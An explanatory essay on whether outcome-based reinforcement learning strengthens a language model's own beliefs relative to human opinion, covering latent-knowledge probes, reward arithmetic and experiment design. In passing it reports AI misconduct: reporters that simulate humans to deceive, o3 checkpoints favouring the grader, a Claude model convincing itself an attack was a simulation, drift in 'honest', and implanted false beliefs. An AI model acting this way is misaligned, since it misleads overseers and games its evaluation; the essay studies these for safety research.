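# Does reinforcement learning on real outcomes make a language model's own beliefs more salient than the human views it learned to imitate?

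## The question and where it came from

Latent knowledge is information that a neural network represents internally but does not necessarily output. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, learn first from text that people wrote, so a good one has to represent what people would say. It may also represent what is true. The two usually agree, but where they differ, a model could have one internal signal for the common human answer and another for its own answer, and later training could strengthen either. The question of whether training on real outcomes strengthens the model's own signal goes back to an exchange between two AI safety researchers, Collin Burns and Paul Christiano, that began in December 2022.

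### Training, features and probes

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a language model to imitate a very large body of text. The model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word), and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually followed more probable. The result is called a base model.

Developers then train the base model further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it imitates example answers, so the objective stays the same and only the texts change. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning after pretraining, separates scores that a deterministic program computes (for example, by checking a maths answer or running software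 tests) from scores that a reward model produces after learning from human preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people, or such a reward model, rate highly. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards an answer or action according to a check against the world or a formal checker, such as whether a proof verifies, how a forecast question resolves, or what result a software tool returns.

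Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations. Models often represent a feature as a direction, meaning a fixed weighted sum of the activations that is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns such a sum. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) built a truth probe by fitting a logistic regression to distinguish a model's activations on 800 true statements from those on 800 false ones.

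A probe of this kind could have picked up either the feature for what the model itself takes to be true (the belief feature) or the feature for what people would say is true (the human-opinion feature). The two features give the same reading on statements that people and capable models agree about, such as that Paris is in France. "Belief" is shorthand here and doesn't imply that a language model believes things as a person does.

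### Reporting the truth, or reporting what a human would conclude

A year before the exchange with Burns, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this difficulty its standard form. It imagines a diamond in a vault, guarded by an AI that predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. The AI must in some sense register the tampering to predict that picture correctly, so the owners would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there. They train a "reporter", an extra output that uses the AI's internal state to answer questions, on cases that people can judge with confidence.

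Two kinds of reporter would pass that training. A direct translator puts what the AI has worked out into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer. Both get the same score as long as the people who label the training cases are right, and their answers differ only when there is tampering that no person could detect. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it copies them.

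Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into a theorem. In their running example, an AI receives temperature, rainfall and wind readings and answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. The developers cannot observe the sunshine, so no reward they set can depend on it directly, and an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluators would judge true can earn the same reward as an honest agent. No training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is therefore guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Experiments are still needed to find out which kind of agent training tends to produce, and whether the honest answer or the one evaluators would judge true stands out more inside the model.

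*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a predictor designed to avoid this ambiguity. It uses one syntax for factual claims and another for what somebody said, so a question in the factual syntax is about the world, not about what people say about it. The text used to train ordinary language models doesn't mark this distinction.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid relying on a model's output. They argued that training a model to imitate people reproduces human errors, and that training it for high ratings can reward errors the raters miss. But truth might still be useful for a model to represent, and the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true could help find it without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS),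 looks for a direction in the model's activations that has this property.

The procedure starts from a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". These two texts, $x^+$ and $x^-$, form a contrast pair. The researcher runs both through the model, records the activations, and subtracts from each "Yes" activation the average over all the "Yes" texts, then does the same for "No". Without that step a probe could succeed merely by detecting which word came last. Finally the researcher fits a linear probe $p$, which turns an activation into a number between 0 and 1, by minimising the average over all questions of two terms:

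$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything would satisfy it, so the confidence term penalises any pair in which neither number is close to zero. For a pair scored 0.9 and 0.2, the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.04. For a pair scored 0.5 and 0.5, they are 0 and 0.25. Because the probe is fitted without labels, it sorts the questions into two groups without indicating which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues tried both readings against the test labels and kept the better one, which slightly overstates the method's accuracy.

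They tested six models on ten datasets, and left one model out of the averages because it had already trained on most of the data. CCS reached 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 for each model's own preferred answers, corrected for a bias towards one label, and 83.7 for a probe fitted with labels. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between the other two methods. In a smaller but more suggestive experiment, they put a string of wrongly answered questions in front of each prompt. Most models were robust to this, but in one, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the outputs fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent while CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8, so something in the activations still tracked the right answers when the outputs had become less accurate.

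CCS cannot determine which feature its probe has found, and *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves why. Let $h$ be any property of the questions that takes the value 0 or 1, and let the probe output $h$ for the "Yes" text and $1-h$ for the "No" text. The two outputs always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. The property could be whether the correct answer is yes, whether most people would answer yes, or even whether the question has an odd number of letters. Human opinion fits the pattern because someone who affirms a statement will normally deny its negation. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe on a particular model's activations can express them. In practice, which feature the search returns depends on what is most prominent in the activations, and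 in one of the paper's experiments that was a fictional character's opinion of a film review.

Salience here means how readily a search without labels finds a feature, and how strongly that feature drives the model's outputs, compared with rival features. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists human beliefs among the features that may be more salient to a model than truth, although its tests used other distractors, such as political leaning and punctuation.

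### Burns's prediction and Christiano's reply

Burns had anticipated part of this in a companion post to the CCS paper, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022). Burns guessed that models at the time had features corresponding very roughly to "what a human would say is true," and nothing beyond that, but that a superhuman model might also have a feature for what the model itself takes to be true.

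The reason to expect this extra feature is that it would help a model predict text. Suppose a prompt lists several very hard questions with correct answers, which the model can work out but no human knows. A good enough predictor should continue the list with more correct answers. To do that, it has to infer that the text comes from a truthful and exceptionally well-informed source, which means representing whether each answer is true. Similarly, models already represent whether a review is favourable because this helps them predict the next sentence.

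Burns saw two serious ways this could fail. First, a model might have superhuman beliefs that never connect to language. Burns compared this to MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, whose superhuman concepts have no connection to words. Such a system may not compute whether an English sentence is true. Second, the model's beliefs might be in readable form, but the search might still return the human-opinion feature, because a model that still predicts human text needs that feature.

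Burns proposed a test for whether a search has found the model's belief or the human answer, and credited the idea to Beth Barnes, another safety researcher. The tester asks questions that only a superhuman system could answer. Since people do not know the answers, the human-opinion feature should be near 50/50, while the belief feature should strongly favor one answer. If those are the only two truth-like features in the model, this difference identifies the belief feature.

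One reader objected that the human-opinion feature could give high-confidence answers in exactly the cases that matter, such as when someone has deceived the people concerned. Burns answered that the tester can choose questions on which people have no opinion. Such questions can still tell the two features apart, but they don't show which feature is more salient when people are confident and wrong.

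The test also works best if truth-like features are few. Burns imagined that one to three bits of further information would usually be enough to pick out the model's beliefs, and thought that even needing ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would not be very different. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed, arguing that a model predicts internet text better if it represents superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, all of which can be consistent under negation.

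There is now some evidence on Burns's guess that models hold only the human answer. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 300 in-character answers for each of 15 historical personas. The model then answered identity questions as the character about 98 per cent of the time. They also probed the model on false statements that the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05. So the model kept a representation of truth separate from the opinions it was expressing. That representation could still be the modern human consensus, because consensus and fact coincide on the statements in the experiment. The result is therefore evidence against the view that a model merely adopts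 the beliefs of whichever speaker it is imitating, but it does not rule out Burns's guess.

Christiano agreed with most of the post in a comment under it. He argued that if truth has a very simple representation, such as a single direction, rival truth-like features should not be much of a problem, because reading off a direction is far simpler than calculating an answer that will look true. He worried more about beliefs that do not connect to language, especially once there is no pretraining text "anchoring their beliefs to human utterances." He therefore thought Go-playing systems, which have never trained on a body of true sentences, would make a good test of these methods. Burns agreed and was already working on something similar. Christiano thought the odds that superhuman models will represent truth in an accessible way were better than even, at least for some time past human level.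 Burns put the odds at 75 to 80 per cent, but most of that probability depended on being allowed to adjust the prompt or the training.

### Two hypotheses about reward

A language model trained on outcomes falls between the cases that Christiano contrasted. It begins with human text and then receives rewards that do not depend on what people would have written. Friedl and colleagues use the discovery of Neptune to illustrate how a hidden fact becomes visible. Astronomers inferred the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846. Similarly, once a forecast resolves, its score can depend on a fact that no rater could see when the model answered. Copying the human view and answering correctly then no longer receive the same reward, so the model is less tied to the human view.

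This suggests that outcome-based reinforcement learning makes the belief feature more salient relative to the human-opinion feature. The companion hypothesis is that RLHF makes an approval feature, which tracks whether a rater would like an answer, more salient relative to the belief feature. Approval differs from human opinion because a rater may mark down a curt answer that everyone accepts as true, and reward a fluent one on a subject the rater knows nothing about. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a summary of the problem by the research group EleutherAI, mentions findings that RLHF lowers honesty and truthfulness unless developers take steps to prevent this. Those findings fit the approval hypothesis, but they concern models' outputs rather than the salience of features in their activations.

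The outcome hypothesis could fail for the reason that worried Christiano. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a later paper with Burns as first author, suggests that when a model acquires superhuman abilities through reinforcement learning or other training, without ever seeing them in text, they may be harder to elicit than anything it could have imitated. The training that makes a model rely less on human views could then also prevent any probe that works on sentences from finding its beliefs.

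### Knowing more, and having knowledge that is more salient

Outcome training may improve a model's answers by teaching it something new, or by making an answer it already represented easier to find and giving that answer more influence over the output. Only the second is a change in salience, so better answers alone do not confirm the hypothesis.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* contains an experiment that comes close to isolating a change in salience. The researchers measured salience by how accurately a linear probe could read the right answer from a model's final activations. On a group of language tasks, a probe fitted to the base model with correct labels averaged 72 per cent, and fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82. When they first fine-tuned the model on error-prone labels from a weaker model and then fitted a probe with correct labels, accuracy was 78 per cent.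 The weaker model's faulty labels are unlikely to have added new knowledge, so the training probably made an existing concept easier to read. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) takes up the same idea, that fine-tuning can make concepts from pretraining more salient without instilling new capabilities. Probe accuracy covers only part of salience, because a feature can be easy to read and still have little effect on what the model outputs.

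The reverse case, knowledge without salience, is easy to construct. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a successor to CCS that labels a dataset without human help. On one task where pretrained models far outdo people, it reached 80 per cent accuracy, as good as training on correct labels, against an estimated 60 per cent for humans. Commercial post-training and prompting with the human labels both fell short of what the model could do. The researchers then applied the method to an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, and it did no better than guessing. A 70-billion-parameter model can detect the word "sun", but the word has no connection with what the model represents as a poem's quality, so the method did not find the preference. An outcome-trained model that scores higher than its base model may have gained knowledge, or what it already knew may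 have become more salient, so the comparison is informative only on questions whose answers the base model already held.

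## Work out which beliefs each reward favours

Reward can strengthen a language model's habit of answering from its own belief or its habit of giving the human view. We can work out which habit a reward strengthens, and how quickly, using a simplified model with a single adjustable number.

### The pull of a reward

Suppose a model follows its own belief with probability $q$ and human opinion with probability $1-q$. Following belief earns an average reward of $R_B$ per question, and following opinion earns $R_H$. The expected reward is then

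$$V = qR_B + (1-q)R_H$$

Training doesn't set $q$ directly. It adjusts a score $z$, which can take any value and which the model converts into a probability. Here $z$ is the log-odds of following belief, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, and a small change in $z$ changes $q$ by $q(1-q)$ times as much. The gradient of expected reward with respect to $z$, which gives the direction and strength of the pull from training, is therefore

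$$\frac{dV}{dz} = q(1-q)\,(R_B - R_H)$$

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives an expression of the same form for a model that chooses between a good and a bad solution.

Training moves the model towards its own beliefs when the reward gap, $R_B - R_H$, is positive, and towards human opinion when it is negative. Questions on which belief and opinion give the same answer add nothing to the gap, because both policies (rules for choosing an answer) earn the same reward on them. The factor $q(1-q)$ affects the speed of the change. It is largest, at 0.25, when the model follows belief half the time, and it falls towards zero as $q$ approaches 0 or 1. Learning is slow at these extremes because the model rarely uses one of the two policies, so training has very little of that behaviour to reward or discourage.

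Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for outcome training, changes the speed of the shift but not its direction. It samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes the answers with positive scores more likely. On a single question where only belief is right, the division replaces $q(1-q)$ with its square root. At $q = 0.01$ the factor is about 0.1 instead of 0.01, so a rarely used belief becomes common sooner. The belief must still appear in a sample before training can reinforce it. In a group of eight answers at $q = 0.01$, the chance that at least one follows belief is about 8 per cent, and when all eight earn the same reward, the group has no effect.

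### An example with 1,000 questions

In an invented set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the model's beliefs and human opinion differ on 100. The model's beliefs are right on 70 of those, so human opinion is right on the other 30. With an outcome reward of one point per correct answer, answering from belief scores 40 more points than answering from human opinion, or 0.04 per question over the whole set.

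Human raters might award the points instead, approving their own opinion on 90 of the disputed questions and the model's belief on the other 10. Opinion then earns 80 more points than belief, or 0.08 per question. At $q = 0.5$, the outcome reward pulls towards belief with a strength of 0.01, and the raters' reward pulls towards opinion with a strength of 0.02. If developers combine the two rewards, the pulls cancel when the raters' reward gets one third of the weight. Above that, the combined reward favours human opinion even though the model also receives points for being right.

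The outcome reward favours belief in this example only because belief is more accurate than opinion. If belief were right on 45 of the 100 disputed questions, the gap would be 0.01 in favour of opinion. Outcome training should therefore make the model defer to people in fields where they know more than it does.

A model can also learn a separate $q$ for each subject. Suppose 60 of the 100 disputed questions are about chemistry, where belief is right on 54, and 40 are about local customs, where it is right on 16. Belief is still right on 70 overall, but the best policy is now to follow belief on chemistry and opinion on customs, which gets 78 right. The same reward would then raise the influence of belief on chemistry questions and lower it on customs questions.

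If the whole set were replaced with maths problems on which nobody disagrees, the gap would be zero. Training might make the model much better at maths, but the reward would not favour the model's own beliefs over human opinions.

One exception arises when the two policies reach the same correct answer through different written reasoning. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives how the ratio between the probabilities of two such outputs changes during training. Each output's update is its probability multiplied by its reward minus the average reward, so the likelier of two equally rewarded outputs gets the larger update. Suppose a model reasons in its own way 30 per cent of the time, reasons as a textbook would 50 per cent of the time, and goes wrong the remaining 20 per cent. The average reward is 0.8, both correct kinds of reasoning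 exceed it by 0.2, and their updates are 0.06 and 0.10. The textbook reasoning's lead therefore grows, even though both kinds earn the same reward. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) makes the same point about rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong. Such a reward is the same for every correct solution, and the model concentrates on some of them because of how training optimises the reward. Training on problems where the two policies agree on the answer can therefore reinforce whichever way of reasoning the base model already used more often.

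Graders also make mistakes. Rad and colleagues summarise a grader by the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the mistakes don't depend on which policy produced the answer, the reward gap is multiplied by this number. A checker that accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones would reduce the gap of 0.04 to 0.028. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, accuracy rose when the number was positive and fell when it was negative. Raters' mistakes, by contrast, lean towards the raters' own opinion. If the ten exceptions in the example are spread evenly, the raters approve 34 per cent of the correct answers to disputed questions and 66 per cent of the wrong ones. On the other 900 questions, their errors favour neither policy.

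### Checked answers, resolved forecasts and tool feedback

Real outcome signals differ mainly in how often they reach a question on which people and the model disagree.

Checked answers include final answers compared with a key, code run against tests, and formal proofs. A proof checker's result doesn't depend on what mathematicians expected. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. But people write answer keys, and if a key repeats a popular mistake, the reward on that question favours the popular opinion, even though the comparison is mechanical. Most keys also cover questions on which informed people agree, so a large training set may contain few disputed questions. Some checks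 can be passed without a correct answer, and then the reward favours any answer that passes.

Forecasts are more promising because a confident consensus can turn out to be wrong, but their outcomes are noisy. An event with a well-judged 70 per cent chance still fails to happen three times in ten, so a single outcome is weak evidence of which source was better. If the model's own belief is right on 55 per cent of the questions where it conflicts with the human view, it takes about 400 such questions for the measured gap to reach twice its standard error. Developers usually score the probabilities a model states instead of yes-or-no answers, but the same principle applies. Where human forecasters are more accurate than the model, the reward favours their views.

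Tool feedback can act in two ways. When a model runs a program and reads the result, it has new evidence in its prompt and can change its answer without any change to its weights. Silver and Sutton count this as learning from experience, alongside changes to the weights. But the adaptation disappears with the prompt, so it cannot make a feature more salient in the model generally. The result can also set the reward, as when passing a test earns a point, and training on that reward changes the weights.

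Showing the model the evidence before it answers can stop the reward from favouring its own beliefs over human opinion. Suppose the model first reads a program's output that settles all 100 disputed questions. A person who read the same output would reach the same conclusions, so the gap between belief and opinion is zero. Training may still reward the model for running the program, or for trusting the output over its first guess. If the model has to answer before it sees the output, the full gap of 0.04 applies.

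*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines whether an agent follows its prior or its evidence when the two disagree, and how outcome training changes this. Training could change the agent's choice only towards actions that had succeeded in its own attempts. The agent learned a new action after enough groups of attempts had included a success with that action, and the researchers could calculate the required number of groups before training. That number held across learning rates, variants of GRPO and model sizes. If a model hardly ever acts on its belief against the consensus, $q(1-q)$ is small, which means in practice that few groups contain a success for training to reinforce.

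### From outputs to representations

All of this concerns what the model outputs. Let $b$ be the reading of the belief feature on a yes-no question and $h$ the reading of the human-opinion feature, each positive for yes and negative for no, and suppose that the log-odds of answering "yes" are

$$\alpha b + \beta h$$

Doubling $b$ has the same effect on the answer as doubling $\alpha$. The reward depends only on the answer, so it cannot determine which change training makes.

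Both changes give the belief feature more influence on outputs, but only a larger $b$ should make it easier to find without labels. Training could also add a skill that works only on the task, without changing $b$ or $\alpha$. For example, a model rewarded for forecasts might learn that questions of the form "Will this happen by June?" usually resolve to no. Its score would rise without any change in its belief about the event or in the influence of that belief.

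Experiments on factual recall mostly suggest that reinforcement learning helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used it to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without written reasoning, giving one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. They removed any fact from the test that also appeared in training. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 30.2 to 46.4 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning left it at 29.5.

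They also sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Among the Natural Questions items that the models initially got wrong, training corrected about 52 per cent of those whose correct answer had appeared 9 to 16 times in the samples, and 6 to 13 per cent of those whose correct answer had never appeared. The trained models did as well with one or two attempts as the originals did with 16 or 32, but most of the difference disappeared at 256 attempts. The original models could therefore already produce most of the correct answers, but with low probability. Training did not meaningfully improve results on SimpleQA, a harder set on which the original models were right at most about 5 per cent of the time.

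*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) separates access from exposure more clearly, using a controlled test. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on facts that seemed to be absent from pretraining text, then tested it on unrelated facts that were common in such text but the model had failed to recall. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test facts from 0 to 10.1 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning on the same data raised it to about 1 per cent. Repeatedly sampling the model's answers and fine-tuning it on the correct ones did nearly as well as reinforcement learning, at 9.6 per cent, so most of the benefit came from training on the model's own fresh answers.

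Zhang and colleagues then compared activations in a base model and the released models trained from it, using 100 questions about medical codes and the same facts written as statements. Training had changed the representations of questions more than those of statements. In the instruction-tuned version, the average similarity to the base model was 0.966 for questions and 0.976 for statements, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. That fits a change in how models look up facts. The difference is small, though, and a large change along one direction, such as the belief feature, could be hidden in an average over all the activations. The released models had also gone through several kinds of training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

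Neither experiment tells belief from human opinion, because the reference answers were facts that people knew and had written down.

### Learning from consequences, or choosing among personas

Silver and Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, expect models that learn from real outcomes to go well beyond human opinion. When an expert rates a proposed action before anyone has tried it, the reward reflects the expert's expectation, and the model cannot discover a strategy that the expert underrates. A grounded reward instead measures what the action led to. To illustrate the limits of imitation, they suggest that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have reasoned about a physical problem in terms of animism, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People moved past each stage by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton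 argue that an agent that can't do this would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge."

If this is right, an outcome-trained model will come to answer correctly even where the whole written record is wrong, as long as it is rewarded on those questions. Its belief feature may still be hard to read. Silver and Sutton expect self-taught systems to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language, and they acknowledge that such systems may be harder to interpret. Their idea of grounding also covers more than whether an answer is true. They allow people to be part of the environment, so a diner's report that a cake tasted good counts as a consequence. Their list of grounded signals includes "likes", and a model rewarded with likes learns from both consequences and human approval.

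A second group of researchers expects less to change. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a language model as having learned in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. *R²A* (2026), a paper on controlling personas, has a formula that makes the claim precise. In a simplified form, the probability of output $y$ given prompt $x$ is

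$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{k} S(k \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, k)$$

where $S(k \mid x)$ is the probability that the model adopts persona $k$, and $P(y \mid x,k)$ is the probability that this persona would write $y$. On a strict selection view, training changes only $S$. Marks and colleagues consider a version of that view, in which fine-tuning works like updating on evidence about who is speaking, and judge it somewhat too strong.

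The strict view still predicts that outcome training on the 1,000 questions would move the model away from popular opinion and towards an informed character, who could still be human. Suppose one persona is right on 70 per cent of disputed questions, and another, who repeats common opinion, is right on 30 per cent. Each correct answer to a disputed question then multiplies the odds in favour of the informed persona by 70/30, so five correct answers multiply them by about 69. Undisputed questions leave the odds unchanged, just as they leave the gradient at zero.

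That makes the model's own belief harder to identify. Suppose human experts would be right on 65 of the 100 disputed questions. Belief and expert opinion differ on 15 of them, with belief right on 10 and the experts on 5. The outcome reward then favours belief over expert opinion by only 0.005 per question, an eighth of belief's advantage over popular opinion. A trained model that has abandoned common misconceptions may just have become better at giving the experts' view.

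As evidence for selection, Marks and colleagues point out that tools for breaking activations into features usually still work after a pretrained model is trained further. One study they cite found that fewer than 1 per cent of features were specific to the later model. They add that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

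We can partly calculate how far reward can shift a model by selecting among answers it can already give. Developers often penalise a model for drifting from its starting point, with a strength $\beta$. At the optimum, the log-odds of one answer over another equal their starting value plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, an answer that starts a thousand times less likely than its rival but earns one more point of reward ends up about 22 times more likely. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns that this kind of jump is easily mistaken for a new capability, and recommends checking whether the base model could already produce the answer with more attempts. *What Broke & Why* reports that reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points, while the share of problems solved at least once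 in 64 attempts fell by about three. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that in the worst case, improving much on a base model may take exponentially many outcome rewards.

A worst-case bound does not rule out new abilities in favourable cases. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) reports that after supervised fine-tuning, followed by training with rewards based on a graph of known facts, a model could chain four or five facts together in ways beyond its baseline. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both results can be right at different stages of training, because training first concentrates on answers that are already likely and may reach unlikely ones if it continues after the likely ones have converged. If so, a short run could look like pure selection even where a longer one would not.

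The essay *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that strong reinforcement learning does more than select among the characters a model has learned to predict. In its example, these are rude Larry, careful Bob and clever, honest Alice. Supervised fine-tuning can push the model towards Bob and Alice, and its reasoning should still read like theirs. With enough reinforcement learning, though, its written reasoning can become less readable and less faithful to what the model is doing, unlike the reasoning of anyone in the training text. The essay leaves open when this change begins. Marks and colleagues have a partial reply to the argument, since a model may treat its written reasoning as a scratchpad rather than something the Assistant says, in which case odd reasoning would not count against their view.

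*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports another sign of change. The researchers took several checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more often, while preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little. Reward had made the model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader, which is different from making its beliefs about the world more influential in general. The result does not settle the dispute over persona selection, because a defender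 of that view could still say the model is playing a character who is keen to please graders.

Comments under a forum copy of *the persona selection model* raise the further possibility, from the scenario *AI 2027*, that heavy training distorts the existing persona instead of replacing it. For example, the meaning of "honest" might shift until a convenient falsehood no longer counts as dishonest. If the model's concept of truth shifted in a similar way, a probe fitted before training could keep giving readings whose meaning had changed.

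*RL creates split personas* argues that training teaches a model to adopt, in each context, whichever values and beliefs earn reward there, and that nothing pushes the model to keep them consistent. Its example is a hacking incident in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, noted that publishing a software package would be an attack if the internet around it were real, and then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. If no training task had ever rewarded concluding that the surroundings were real, reward would have favoured the opposite conclusion whether or not it was true. The essay predicts that such a model would judge the same surroundings sensibly if someone simply asked about them. In the gradient, $q$ could therefore be close to 1 in one setting and close to 0 in another, and salience measured in conversation might not match salience when the model is working on a task.

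## Choose the questions, the measurements and the control runs

A fair test of the outcome hypothesis starts before any training, because better answers alone don't show that a belief has become more salient. The experimenter uses the base model to pick the questions, measures that model's features, trains several copies of it with different rewards, and repeats the same measurements on each copy.

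### Give each question three labels

Each item is a yes-no question with three labels: the fact, the answer people give, and the base model's own belief. The disagreement set contains the items on which people and the model differ. Some of these should be questions that the model gets wrong and people get right. If the model were right on every item in the set, its belief would always match the fact, and nobody could tell which of the two a probe follows.

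The human answer should come from a survey, since an experimenter can easily be wrong about what people think. The model can be wrong too, and a human-opinion feature can only track the model's estimate of public opinion, so it helps to ask the model separately what most people would say. Items on which that estimate contradicts the survey are not useful for finding the feature.

The model's belief is the hardest label to get. One method is to ask each question in many wordings, including negated ones, and keep only the questions with consistent answers. This removes guesses and answers caused by a bias towards "yes", but a model that has learned a popular mistake can repeat it consistently in every wording.

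Another method is to let the model reason before it answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) sampled five pieces of reasoning about each case from two models, then asked several times for a probability after each piece. About half the variation in the probabilities for each case came from which piece of reasoning the model wrote. A single reasoned answer is therefore a poor estimate, and the experimenter should average over several. Reasoning can also produce a belief the model did not hold before. If outcome training improves the reasoning, that alone will change the labels, so the experimenter should fix the labels on the base model and re-estimate them separately after training.

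A third method is to offer bets. A bet that wins $r$ points if an event happens and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when the probability of the event is above $1/(r+1)$. A model that accepts at $r=4$ but refuses at $r=2$ is acting as if the probability were between 20 and 33 per cent. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was framed as a bet than when the prompt stated the equivalent threshold. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

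Smolin and Wilder combined these kinds of evidence. They put 16 prompts about each of 500 cases to a model, asking for probabilities, decisions and bets, in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They then assumed that a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-no decision $j$, they fitted

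$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes}_j)}{1-P(\text{yes}_j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $\alpha_j$ sets how much belief the model needs before it says yes, and $\beta_j$ sets how sharply it switches. For the most capable models, a $z$ estimated from some answers ranked the others correctly in 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons. For the best of them, simply asking for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the answers together. An experimenter with a strong model can therefore ask for a probability in a few wordings, and keep the full set of prompts for weaker models.

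None of these methods shows whose belief $z$ is. A model that consistently answered as an average person would also give 16 coherent answers. Challenging the model helps a little. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote a false claim as if it came from a model fine-tuned to play a historical character, then replied that many experts disagreed. When the character would have believed the false claim, the model defended it only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for true claims that the character would also have accepted. It still gave up about a third of the true claims, so backing down is weak evidence that a model doesn't believe something.

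The experimenter can also check the methods on known beliefs that were implanted in a model. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on synthetic documents that assert a false claim. Truth probes then tended to classify the implanted claim as true and the correct claim as false. A method that can't recover an implanted belief is unlikely to recover one that the model formed itself.

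### Why public lists of misconceptions are now weak tests

A list of common misconceptions is the obvious source of disputed questions, and the best-known list was a good one at first. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which cover 38 categories and which some people would answer wrongly. They tried an initial batch on GPT-3, threw out the questions it consistently got right, and kept 437. They then used what they learned to write another 380, which they didn't test on the model first. The best model in the paper answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for a person who could look things up.

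Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized GPT-3 replied that it would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest replied that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues called answers like the second one imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are likely in the training text. A model that predicts human text better will produce more of them. The list therefore showed how strongly human text could pull the answers of 2021 models away from the facts.

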